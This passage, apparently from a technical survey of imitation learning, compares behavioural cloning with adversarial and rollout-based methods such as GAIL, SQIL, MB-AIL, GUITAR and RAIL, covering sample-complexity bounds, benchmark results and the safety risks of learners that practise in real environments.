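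This does not by itself show a large advantage for GAIL, because ε₂ already includes the effects of compounding. In the toy road example, the learner leaves the road with probability 0.001 per step and never returns. With γ = 0.99, it spends 9 per cent of its discounted time on the shoulder, so its return is 91 instead of 100. For this learner, multiplying the action error of 0.001 by 100² gives 10, close to the actual loss of 9, and multiplying the occupancy mismatch of 0.09 by 100 gives exactly 9. A linear bound helps only if training can make the mismatch small, and Xu and colleagues warn that their result does not make GAIL better overall.

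With limited data, behavioural cloning can compare favourably with GAIL. For deterministic, realizable policies, the bound for cloning falls as 1/m, where m is the number of recorded state-action pairs, while the bound for GAIL has a term that falls only as 1/√m. In GAIL, a simple set of discriminators generalises better from a few demonstrations, but it can miss differences between learner and expert that affect the reward.

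### Long tasks with very few demonstrations

Adversarial methods can nearly match an expert in simulated walking tasks of 1,000 steps after a single demonstration, but none of this explains why. The usual worst-case bound on their loss is of order H√(S/n), where H is the largest possible loss, S is the number of states and n is the number of demonstrations. When S is greater than n, the bound exceeds H and so guarantees nothing.

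Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, looked for an explanation in the tasks. In many tasks, a wrong action leads to a bad state that the learner cannot leave, as when a walking robot falls and the episode ends. They analysed TV-AIL, an adversarial method that minimises the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In such tasks, its loss is at most of order min{1, √(S/n)}, regardless of the task's length.

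Rollouts can reduce the demonstrations needed because later steps give information about earlier ones. Suppose that at step 300 a robot is in a pose missing from the recording. If it falls, it will match none of the expert's behaviour for the remaining 700 steps, whereas the right action would let it still match all of that behaviour. The right action therefore allows a smaller distance between the robot's behaviour and the expert's, although no demonstration shows that action. The last step has no later step to provide this information, which is consistent with a remaining loss of about one step's reward.

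TV-AIL can lose of order H√(S/n) in other tasks. In the hard cases, the state never changes, whatever the learner does, so later states give no information about which action was right and the task splits into H separate problems. Mistakes do not compound in such a task, and the counting argument for cloning gives a loss of order SH/n. With 100 demonstrations per state, the losses are 0.01H for cloning and 0.1H for TV-AIL, ignoring constants.

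### Counting demonstrations and rollouts separately

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) bounds the number of demonstrations and the number of rollouts separately. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, searches for the reward in a set 𝓡 and the dynamics in a set 𝓟. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy acts for one episode.
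2. The program updates the reward so that the expert scores higher than the learner's past policies. It uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.
3. It keeps every transition model that explains the learner's past transitions almost as well as the best one does.
4. It chooses the policy and the remaining model that together promise the highest return, which sends the learner towards parts of the environment it does not yet understand.

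After K rounds, the output is a policy drawn at random from all those used. To come within ε of the expert's return, when the total reward is at most 1, the algorithm needs about

$$n\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations and}\quad K\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d_E\log|\mathcal P|}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{rollouts},$$

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, and σ² is the largest variance among the policies the algorithm may use. The eluder dimension, d_E, is roughly the number of different situations the learner must try before it can predict the rest. The set of rewards determines the number of demonstrations, and the set of transition models mainly determines the number of rollouts. The horizon enters only through logarithms.

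Li and colleagues also put earlier results on this scale. For a deterministic expert and a finite number of states, cloning needs of order HS/ε demonstrations. MB-TAIL, an adversarial method from 2023 that learns the dynamics from rollouts, needs √H·S/ε. It also needs HS²A/ε² rollouts, where A is the number of actions. For a task with H = 100, S = 10, A = 3 and ε = 0.1, and with constants ignored, the numbers are:

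| | Cloning | MB-TAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Factor due to the horizon | 100 | 10 |
| Demonstrated episodes | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes of the learner's own | 0 | 3,000,000 |

Saving one demonstration takes about 330 rollouts. Halving ε doubles both demonstration counts but quadruples the number of rollouts. The last row uses the bound in Li and colleagues' table. Elsewhere, their paper gives a different bound, which on the same scale is H²S²A/ε, or 30,000,000 rollouts for this task.

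The lower bound on the number of rollouts is of order σ²(log|𝓟|)²e^(−n)/ε². With ten demonstrations (n = 10), the factor e^(−n) is already below 0.00005, so the claim that MB-AIL uses close to the fewest possible rollouts holds only when demonstrations are extremely scarce.

### When cloning needs fewer demonstrations

With general sets of policies and rewards, the comparison depends on what is random:

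| Expert | Dynamics | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Either | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Deterministic | Random | 1/ε | 1/ε² |

The cloning entries come from Foster and colleagues' analysis of the logarithmic loss. Each entry is multiplied by log|Π| for cloning or log|𝓡| for MB-AIL, and the 1/ε² entries are also multiplied by a variance.

On the field with 1,000 positions and three actions there are 3^1000 deterministic policies, so log|Π| is about 1,099. If the learner knows that the expert is heading for one of 100 places, log|𝓡| is only 4.6. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the dynamics are random and the variance is at its maximum of 0.25. MB-AIL then has the better bound until ε falls to about 0.001. But if each position can separately have a reward of 0 or 1, log|𝓡| is 693, and cloning has the better bound for any ε below about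 0.16. If only one reward function is possible, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations.

Random dynamics hurt occupancy matching because they make the expert's occupancy measure harder to estimate. Suppose a traffic light is red in half of all episodes, and the expert always stops at red. By chance, 45 of 100 demonstrations show a red light. Cloning learns the rule from one of them. A learner that minimises total variation distance meets a red light half the time but tries to match the recorded frequency of 45 per cent. If it always stops, it exceeds that frequency by 5 percentage points. If it stops at only nine red lights in ten, it matches the frequency but runs a red light in 5 per cent of episodes, which the expert never does. The distance is the same in both cases, so the objective does not favour always stopping. GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence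 would favour it here, so not all adversarial methods fail in this way.

Li and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as evidence of a fundamental gap between cloning and adversarial imitation. Their lower bounds do not prove this, because the hard task used to derive them has an expert that acts at random. The gap is also between methods rather than between learners with and without access to the environment, since a learner with access can still use cloning.

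One experiment tested the role of the reward set on a 9 × 9 grid with the goal in one corner, unreliable movements and a single demonstration. The learner used a table of Q values and gave a reward of 1 to what the expert had done. When every cell had its own reward, the learner did about as well as behavioural cloning. When neighbouring cells shared a reward (reducing the number of separate regions from 81 to as few as 9), the learner came close to the best possible score. This supports the idea that simple rewards help, but the learner was not MB-AIL, and the cloned policy was a weak baseline because it acted at random outside the demonstrated states.

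In a separate test with neural networks, halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score (4,170 to 4,110), while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width reduced the score to 705. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that rewards are simpler than policies. The test is only suggestive, because a small policy network may also fail because it is harder to train.

### Matching rewards or action values

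Swamy and colleagues explain the different dependence on the horizon by what each method compares. They call the average of a function over a policy's behaviour a *moment*. A learner can match moments of rewards or of action values. Their bounds, with μ for recoverability as before, are:

| What the learner matches | States where it compares | Access needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Its own and the expert's | Rollouts | εH |
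| Its own action values | The expert's | Demonstrations only | εH² |
| The expert's action values | Its own | Rollouts and expert queries | εμH |

GAIL belongs in the first row, cloning in the second and DAgger in the third. A reward covers one step, whereas an action value can be the sum of as many as H rewards. Without rollouts, the learner cannot tell which actions have large long-term effects, so in the worst case any mismatch loses reward of order H. When mismatches are judged by the expert's action values, the expert could take over after a mistake, so the loss is at most μ. ε measures a different mismatch in each row, as in the comparison by Xu, Li and Yu.

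Recoverability depends on the rewards under consideration as well as on the expert. A van that slips onto the shoulder and loses its load can recover at once if the reward depends only on its position, but it loses reward for the rest of the episode if the reward also depends on having the load on board.

When mistakes are irreversible, a learner with rollouts still needs to be precise. Swamy and colleagues construct tasks in which an action error of κ in a single state causes a loss of order κH², even if the learner has both rollouts and expert queries. As with cloning, the error rate has to shrink as 1/H to keep the loss proportional to H. This is consistent with the 2022 result of Xu and colleagues, in which fatal mistakes made imitation easier, because they assume the learner finds the policy that best matches the demonstrations. Fatal mistakes make the right action easy to identify from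 few demonstrations, but any error that remains after training still causes a very large loss.

Finding that policy can be the main difficulty. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With three actions and ten steps, a learner that matches action values at given states compares three options at each step, or 30 in total. A learner that matches rewards has to consider whole paths, of which there are 3^10, or 59,049. Matching rewards may therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

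### Learners that have to make some mistakes

Unlike the learners considered so far, a misspecified learner cannot copy the expert exactly, even in principle, so it must trade errors in some situations for errors in others. Suppose the learner drives a car whose camera cannot distinguish two bends. The expert steers left at bend A, which occurs in 60 per cent of episodes, and right at bend B, which occurs in the rest. A wrong turn at A loses one step, but a wrong turn at B puts the car in a ditch for the remaining 100 steps.

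A cloned policy that always takes the more common action steers left and loses an average of 40 steps per episode, while steering right at both bends would lose only 0.6. The demonstrations contain no wrong turns at either bend, so the learner could not discover this difference from any number of them, but it could from a few rollouts. An adversarial reward would also favour steering right, because the ditch does not appear in the expert's data.

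*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument, first showing that expert data need not be the obstacle. If the dynamics are known, a tournament that compares every pair of available policies finds one whose loss is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest occupancy mismatch among them, plus a sampling error. This is computationally infeasible for neural-network policies because there are too many pairs to compare.

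The number of environment steps can also be prohibitive. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a 2024 result showing that, for some tasks and sets of policies, any algorithm needs on the order of 2^H queries to the expert or the environment to get close to the best policy. For H = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ queries. Rollouts therefore help a misspecified learner efficiently only when the task has additional structure.

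The condition they propose is approximate *policy completeness*. Let A(s,a) be the advantage of an action, the amount by which it improves on the current policy's expected return. For a given policy and reward, the error is

$$\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\max_a A(s,a)\Big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A(s,a)\big],$$

averaged over the expert's states. The first term is the improvement from choosing the best action in every state, and the second is the improvement the learner's own policies can achieve. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest difference for any policy and reward in the allowed sets. The learner may choose different actions from the expert, provided they bring almost as much improvement.

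Their algorithm, GUITAR, reduces the search by starting rollouts from chosen states instead of always from the beginning. In the theoretical version, it works backwards from the last step. With unlimited expert data and k rounds, its loss is at most of order

$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{k}},$$

where ε_opt is the error of the reinforcement learning step. More computation can reduce the last two terms but not the first. If ε_Π stays constant as tasks get longer, the loss from misspecification grows only linearly. But ε_Π can be as large as H, in which case the bound is quadratic again.

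Starting rollouts from the expert's states can waste effort if the learner cannot reach them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend also starting from states visited by a policy that the learner can carry out, such as those in weaker demonstrations from the same robot. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the expert's route. Only GUITAR solved the maze. Cloning did poorly, and adversarial learners failed whether they started from the beginning or from the expert's states. In a milder version of the task, a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half of the expert's route, and GUITAR learned faster than the adversarial learner that started from the expert's states.

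Another test changed the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges, so the program could no longer place the learner in the expert's states without deforming its body. GUITAR started from states suited to the new body and learned faster than a method that always began at the normal start. Cloned policies again performed poorly.

In these tests, the additional states came from the best policy the learner could carry out. Training is supposed to find that policy, so an engineer would usually have only states from a worse one. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness condition also does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake. For example, a learner that falls off a cliff may be unable to get back even if the completeness error is small.

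## What experiments show the rollouts add

In theory, the value of rollouts depends on the task, so only experiments can show how many demonstrations rollouts save. In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. Later studies have mostly used similar tasks.

### GAIL's original tests

For each task, Ho and Ermon trained an expert on the true reward, recorded it, and gave the learners datasets of several sizes. Each recording contained about 50 state-action pairs. Cloning trained on 70 per cent of the pairs and stopped when its error on the other 30 per cent no longer fell. GAIL had the same recordings and the same policy architecture, and could also act in the simulator. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, the average results come to:

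| Task | Fewest recordings | Cloning | GAIL | Most recordings | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 29 | 100 | 10 | 87 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 1 | 56 | 98 | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 62 | 97 | 10 | 76 | 98 |
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | −61 | 18 | 98 | 89 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 101 | 25 | 84 | 108 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 101 | 25 | 95 | 100 |
| Walker | 4 | 0 | 73 | 25 | 24 | 102 |
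| Ant | 4 | 39 | 76 | 25 | 77 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 107 | 240 | 59 | 108 |

On the last five tasks, which involve walking or running, GAIL scored at least 72 with every dataset size. With four recordings, GAIL did better on HalfCheetah and Hopper than cloning did with 25, and about as well on Ant. With 80 recordings on Humanoid, GAIL outscored the expert, while cloning's score stayed below 60 even with 240.

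Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target. With four recordings, cloning scored 82, while GAIL did worse than a random policy. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to 28. With 11 recordings, both methods scored 95. Reacher may suit cloning because a slightly wrong movement leaves the arm near its intended path, so one mistake doesn't necessarily lead to others.

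Some of GAIL's advantage comes from the rollouts alone. Ho and Ermon also tested two older methods that use weighted sums of features instead of a classifier, and gave them the same number of environment steps as GAIL. With four Hopper recordings, one of these methods matched the expert. With 80 Humanoid recordings, both scored 53, compared with 13 for cloning. But both did worse than a random policy on Ant, so the more flexible classifier was also needed there.

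The scores for the five walking and running tasks are less certain than they look, because Ho and Ermon report repeated training, with seven policies per setting, only for the other four tasks. With 4, 11, 18 and 25 Walker recordings, cloning scored 0, 89, 19 and 24. Extra data should not lower the score by 70 points, so the drop from 89 to 19 probably reflects an unlucky training run.

Termination bias also makes GAIL's high scores on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid weaker evidence of imitation. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so GAIL's score of 101 there, compared with −4 for behavioural cloning, is stronger evidence that GAIL imitates well from few demonstrations.

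### Recordings with most steps removed

A full episode of these walking tasks can last 1,000 steps, so a recording of 50 pairs omits most of it. Later researchers have also kept only every 20th pair. Orsini and colleagues did so to make their tasks harder, and in 2025 Chirra and colleagues still described it as standard practice.

Thinning removes more of cloning's information than of GAIL's, because GAIL still has every step of its own rollouts. Four complete episodes would contain 4,000 pairs, more than three times as many as 25 thinned episodes. On the toy road, a complete drive of 1,000 steps almost certainly includes a slip onto the shoulder and the expert's correction. If the engineer keeps only every 20th pair, the chance that no correction remains is about 61 per cent.

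People who record an expert would normally keep every step, so a practical comparison should use complete recordings. Thinning probably reduced the useful data by less than a factor of 20, since neighbouring steps of a steady gait are much alike. But Ho and Ermon did not train cloning on complete episodes, so we can't tell from their results how much of GAIL's advantage came from thinning.

### Later comparisons

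Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, see little practical justification for thinning. They did keep only every 20th step, but they started from a million, which left about 50,000 pairs per task. That is 250 times as many as four of the original recordings contain. They also gave every method an equal budget for finding good settings, so that no method could win just because its designers had tuned it more carefully. Average scores over five training runs were:

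| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |

With this much data, cloning beat GAIL on three of the four tasks. Rollouts still helped on some tasks when the learner used them without a classifier. Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) uses a fixed measure of similarity to reward state-action pairs that resemble the expert's, and can subtract a penalty for pairs that resemble the learner's own. It clearly beat cloning on Hopper and Walker2D, was close on Ant and did worse on HalfCheetah. The hyperparameter search switched off the penalty on half of the tasks, so rewarding similarity to the expert was sometimes enough.

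On Walker2D, even the learner with the true reward (last row) reached less than half the demonstrations' score, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was limiting every method that relied on it. On HalfCheetah the same algorithm did very well with the true reward, which suggests that GAIL's learned reward caused its failure there. GAIL's score of 13 on Hopper may instead be due to termination bias. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave GAIL the AIRL reward without absorbing states, which may have encouraged the robot to fall over at once.

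In 2025, Li and colleagues compared cloning, GAIL and their model-based method MB-AIL, using 64 expert recordings per task and three training runs. They also included OPT-AIL, an adversarial method from 2024. As percentages of the expert's score, the results were:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79 | 58 | 6 |
| GAIL | 89 | 81 | 27 |
| OPT-AIL | 95 | 91 | 34 |
| MB-AIL | 96 | 90 | 99 |

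Every method with rollouts did better than cloning, but by widely varying amounts. GAIL reached only 27 per cent on Humanoid. In 2016 it had exceeded the expert there, using 80 thinned recordings and 75 million environment steps. The two studies used different experts and implementations, so we cannot tell how much GAIL's score depends on how researchers ran it. MB-AIL's near-perfect Humanoid score comes from the team that designed the method and still needs an independent test with equal tuning.

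Chirra and colleagues improved the experimental design by averaging over 16 training runs and fixing every robot episode at 1,000 steps, so a learner could not gain reward by surviving longer or ending early. But they used these controls to compare adversarial reward functions with one another. A similar test that included cloning, complete recordings and equal tuning would give a better estimate of what the rollouts add.

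### A car facing across the track

In the studies above, the learner starts in the same sort of position as the expert. Reddy and colleagues varied the starting position in their 2019 tests of SQIL. In the game Car Racing, all 20 demonstrations begin with the car facing along the track. For a second test, they turned the car by 90 degrees, so it first had to make a tight turn through the grass and back onto the road. No demonstration shows this manoeuvre. Average rewards over 100 episodes after training were:

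| | Usual start | Car turned by 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −68 | −21 |
| Cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

When the car started in its usual position, behavioural cloning nearly matched the expert, so rollouts could add almost nothing. Behavioural cloning tended to drive straight ahead into the grass when the car started sideways, while SQIL learned to turn back and reached 78 per cent of the expert's reward.

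GAIL also acted in the environment, but did no better than a random policy from either start. GAIL and SQIL both used deep Q-learning here, so Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap between them to the difference in rewards. They suspect the main difficulty was training GAIL's discriminator on camera-like images. Using GAIL's original reward, without the correction for termination bias, made little difference. The learner therefore needed a usable reward as well as access to rollouts.

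On three Atari games, SQIL beat cloning and corrected GAIL. Uncorrected GAIL matched SQIL on Space Invaders and beat it on Breakout, where its bias towards survival suits the game. SQIL also beat cloning and performed about as well as GAIL on Humanoid and HalfCheetah. That comparison is weak because Reddy and colleagues reported SQIL's best ten consecutive training episodes and took the scores for the other two methods from an earlier publication.

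### Removing parts of SQIL in Lunar Lander

The most informative experiment is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time and measure the effect. Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a target. They trained all methods on the same 100 demonstrations, then tested each method from the usual start and from a starting position that appears in none of the demonstrations. The table gives the proportion of successful landings, averaged over five training runs.

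| Method | Unfamiliar start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL without rollouts | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL with rollouts from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| SQIL without information about the next state | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Cloning with a penalty on implied rewards | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, corrected for termination bias | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, uncorrected | 0.98 | 0.95 |
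| Random policy | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The first two rows differ only in the rollouts. Removing them changes the success rate by 0.01 from the usual start, but lowers it from 0.89 to 0.12, about the level of a random policy, from the unfamiliar start. The rollouts therefore made a large difference only when the demonstrations didn't cover the states the learner would meet.

The rollouts had this effect even though the weight on the learner's transitions was only one millionth. A likely explanation is that a very small term can still determine a state's value if no other term in the loss involves that state.

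A second variant kept the learner's rollouts but set the discount factor γ to 0, so the value of an action no longer included the value of the next state. This removed the information about where actions lead, and the loss simply pulled the values of the learner's own actions towards zero. Success from the unfamiliar start fell to 0.41, so SQIL was using the rollouts to learn the dynamics.

This variant still did much better than SQIL without rollouts, and the toy road may show why. If the learner has tried both steering left and steering straight on the shoulder, and both now have a value of zero, it chooses between them at random and returns to the road within a few steps. A network with no data from the shoulder could assign a high value to steering straight and never return. Part of the rollouts' benefit may therefore come from avoiding confident mistakes in unfamiliar states, although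 Reddy and colleagues did not test this.

In a third variant, a policy that chose random actions collected the rollouts. The program could still learn the dynamics from these transitions, but success was only 0.47. A spacecraft firing its engines at random probably crashes or drifts away before reaching the states that matter for a controlled landing. Rollouts from the current policy change as it improves, so they supply data on the mistakes it still makes.

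### What the unfamiliar start does and doesn't test

SQIL and GAIL trained from the same new starting positions used to test them. Cloning could not, because it had no demonstrations from those positions and could not act during training. The tests with the sideways car and the displaced spacecraft therefore show how much it helps to practise in the test conditions, and the 0.77 advantage in Lunar Lander is an estimate of that benefit.

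Reddy and colleagues present the Car Racing result as evidence that SQIL can generalise to a new distribution of starting positions. A stricter test would train SQIL only from the usual start, then test it with the car turned. The training rollouts would still include some early mistakes, but perhaps none that left the car facing across the track. The published scores do not show how SQIL would perform in that test.

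The comparison also gives SQIL and GAIL environment rollouts but gives cloning no additional resource. A designer who expects sideways starts could record a few demonstrations from that position, or add noise to the expert's controls as Zhang and colleagues did. If an expert is available, this may be easier than building an environment for the learner to practise in. Rollouts have a clearer advantage when the expert is no longer available or cannot safely demonstrate a recovery.

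The Lunar Lander results do not show whether SQIL is better than GAIL. From the unfamiliar start, SQIL scored 0.89 and the uncorrected version of GAIL scored 0.98. The corrected version, which the main results use, scored 0.67. The uncorrected version's reward is always negative, which favours short episodes and so suits a game where success means landing. GAIL also used TRPO in this game, whereas SQIL used soft Q-learning, so the methods differed in more than their rewards.

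The reported rates are the best over 100 consecutive training episodes, so luck inflates them. If a policy always had an 85 per cent chance of success, the best of ten separate blocks of 100 episodes would average about 90 per cent. Small differences in the table, such as cloning's 0.93 against the expert's 0.89, therefore mean little. The drop from 0.89 to 0.12 is far too large for this selection to explain.

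### Human demonstrators

The experts in the original GAIL and SQIL tests were trained neural networks. Ho and Ermon trained the GAIL experts with TRPO, the same algorithm GAIL uses to update its policy, so the learner can probably reproduce the experts' behaviour. Human demonstrators, however, may pause, rely on memory or handle the same situation differently from one attempt to the next.

Orsini and colleagues compared demonstrations from humans with demonstrations from trained networks on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. The source of the demonstrations affected both which reward function worked best and how well adversarial imitation worked. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods developed only on artificial data may do badly on human data.

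The discriminator generally did slightly better when it received the expert's actions as well as the states, but with human demonstrations of opening a door, it did better without the actions. Human hand movements may contain details that are unnecessary for the task or hard for the learner to reproduce, so matching only their effects can be easier.

The study compares adversarial methods with one another, so it does not show whether rollouts would help a learner trained on human demonstrations outperform cloning. Theory suggests they would, because a learner that cannot copy a person exactly can use rollouts to find out which errors are harmful. Orsini and colleagues also found that scaling the network's inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. Scaling improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, so settings chosen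 with an artificial expert may not suit human data.

### Driving

Highway driving is a natural application for these methods. In *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, Zhu and Zhao (2021) point out that engineers can easily collect large amounts of human driving data, but letting a policy practise on real roads could be dangerous. This is almost the reverse of the original GAIL tests, where demonstrations were scarce and simulated steps plentiful. With so much data, behavioural cloning should do well in ordinary traffic, and Zhu and Zhao report that it has produced successful systems that steer directly from camera images.

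Recording more ordinary driving may still capture very few skids, near misses or cars facing the wrong way. SQIL's rollouts helped in these situations in Car Racing, and a simulator lets the learner practise them without endangering anyone. But Car Racing has no other traffic. If a highway simulator only replays recorded vehicles, the learner would be matching human behaviour among vehicles that do not brake or move aside when the learner leaves the original driver's path.

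A simulator with responsive traffic needs a model of how other drivers behave, and errors in that model affect every rollout. In 2021, Zhu and Zhao considered research on interaction with other road users still highly preliminary. They also warned that small changes in the definitions of states, actions and rewards can produce substantially different driving policies. Good results in a highway simulator therefore need a separate check against how human drivers behave in situations that its designers did not use to build it.

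## What can go wrong while the learner acts

Nearly all the rollouts described so far took place in simulators, where a crash wastes only computing time. On a real road or robot, every training rollout puts a partly trained policy in control of something it can damage. Behavioural cloning avoids this during training, but a cloned policy may then encounter unfamiliar states for the first time when it is deployed.

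### Learning to leave bad states by entering them

Ho and Ermon started every run with random weights, so GAIL's first policies acted almost at random. Suppose the toy road has a ditch beyond the shoulder, and steering right from the shoulder puts the car in the ditch and ends the episode. If there are no gusts and steering left on the road changes nothing, a policy that chooses among the three actions at random reaches the ditch after nine steps on average. A first GAIL round of 50,000 steps would therefore include about 5,600 trips into the ditch before the policy's first update.

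Expert driving demonstrations cannot prevent the learner from driving into a ditch during training. They show that the expert stays on the road, but not that a car on the shoulder ends up in the ditch if it steers right. In SQIL, an untrained network may happen to give that action a high value. Unless the network generalises correctly from other states, the value stays high until the replay buffer contains a transition from the shoulder into the ditch, which the learner usually has to produce by driving there.

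Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as many environment steps as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward, so demonstrations did not shorten training much. Orsini and colleagues found that adversarial training usually makes a cloned policy worse at first, so even a learner that starts from one may go through a dangerous period.

### States that cannot be reset

The estimate of 5,600 trips assumes that someone puts the car back on the road each time. A simulator can do this with one command, but resetting a real robot may take a person several minutes. Some outcomes, such as an injured pedestrian, cannot be undone.

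Even a small chance of irreversible damage adds up over a long training run. If the chance is one in 10,000 per episode, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one such accident in 10,000 episodes.

Damage can also spoil the training data. If no one tows the car out of the ditch, every later transition comes from the ditch and contains no information about driving on the road. If the car returns to the road with a bent axle, it responds differently to the same steering. SQIL's replay buffer then mixes transitions from before and after the accident, so the Q network learns values for an average of the undamaged and damaged cars.

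### A crash scored like a detour

Because SQIL's reward for a crash is the same as for a harmless detour, the crash counts as worse only if it reduces later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the learner otherwise matches the expert. As before, each step on the road then has an average reward of 0.5, and staying on the road is worth 5. Four departures from the expert's behaviour compare as follows, again using an ordinary maximum in place of the soft value:

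| What the car does | Reward at that step | Discounted later rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes needlessly, then drives on | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Hits a cyclist, then drives on | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Turns onto an empty side road and never returns | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Drives into the ditch | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the car hits a cyclist and then continues along the road as in the demonstrations, it loses no more reward than if it had braked needlessly. It loses ten times as much for taking a wrong turn, even though that harms no one.

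GAIL's usual reward has the same limitation. With the best discriminator, it is zero, its minimum, for any action that the expert never takes, whether harmless or harmful. If the learner otherwise matches the expert, the worst possible event therefore reduces its discounted return by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much as one harmless deviation does, or 100 times for γ = 0.99.

This limit affects how much risk a learner will take. Suppose an expert takes a bend at full speed, but the learner steers less precisely and has a 0.5 per cent chance of crashing fatally at that speed. It could remove the risk by slowing down for one step, which the expert never does. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.69 per step, slowing down loses 0.69, while the risk of a crash loses about 0.35 on average. The learner therefore earns more reward on average by keeping its speed, though a safety engineer would almost certainly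 slow down.

A learner still in training faces this choice, and a misspecified one faces it even after training. A learner that matched the expert exactly would not, because it would steer just as precisely. If the reward is always negative, termination bias can even make a fatal crash attractive.

### Rare failures behind a good average

An occupancy measure is an average over many episodes, so a small mismatch can come from frequent minor errors or rare severe ones. Suppose one learner drives on the shoulder for one step of every 100-step episode. Another drives perfectly in 99 episodes out of 100 but stays on the shoulder for the whole of the other one. Both spend 1 per cent of their time there, so a discriminator that receives only the car's position cannot distinguish them.

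Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, examined GAIL's worst episodes on five of its original tasks. They used the experts that Ho and Ermon had published and measured the cost of each episode with the task's true cost function. Their main measure was *conditional value at risk* (CVaR),

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\mid Z\ge \mathrm{VaR}_{0.9}(Z)\big],$$

where Z is the cost of an episode and VaR₀.₉(Z) is the level that the cost stays within 90 per cent of the time. CVaR is thus roughly the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. For the two learners above, counting one unit of cost for each step on the shoulder, it is 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

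On most of the tasks, GAIL's worst episodes were much worse than the expert's. Santara and colleagues therefore developed RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning), which adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective. During training, this term gives extra weight to the episodes the discriminator scores as least like the expert's. The table gives the average true reward in the worst tenth of episodes. The last column gives RAIL's improvement over GAIL as a percentage of the absolute value of the expert's figure.

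| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 | 60.6 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 | 89.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 | 21.6 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 | 25.1 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 | 72.8 |

GAIL can have a high average score and still do very badly in some episodes. In Ho and Ermon's tests on the Humanoid task, its average score was slightly above the expert's. When Santara and colleagues ran GAIL on the same task, its worst episodes earned less than a third as much as the expert's worst episodes. Walker was the exception, with GAIL's worst episodes better than the expert's.

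These figures are imprecise because each comes from 50 episodes, so the worst tenth is only about five episodes. Santara and colleagues also tuned the weight of the CVaR term for each task but kept Ho and Ermon's GAIL settings. The finding about GAIL itself is better supported on Hopper and Humanoid, where histograms of 250 episodes also showed more episodes with very poor results for GAIL than for the expert.

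RAIL's result on Hopper is better than imitation should produce. The expert scored about 3,755 or more in nine episodes out of ten but averaged 2,675 in the worst tenth, which suggests that it sometimes falls. An exact copy would fall equally often, but RAIL's policy apparently fell less often.

RAIL has no direct measure of harm, because the costs it uses in training come from the discriminator. It would treat hitting the cyclist much as GAIL does. It also reduces risk only in the finished policy, but the learner still has to act during training. Santara and colleagues suggest letting the learner act in a simulator while it learns from real demonstrations, but they did not test this.

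### Rewards based on irrelevant features

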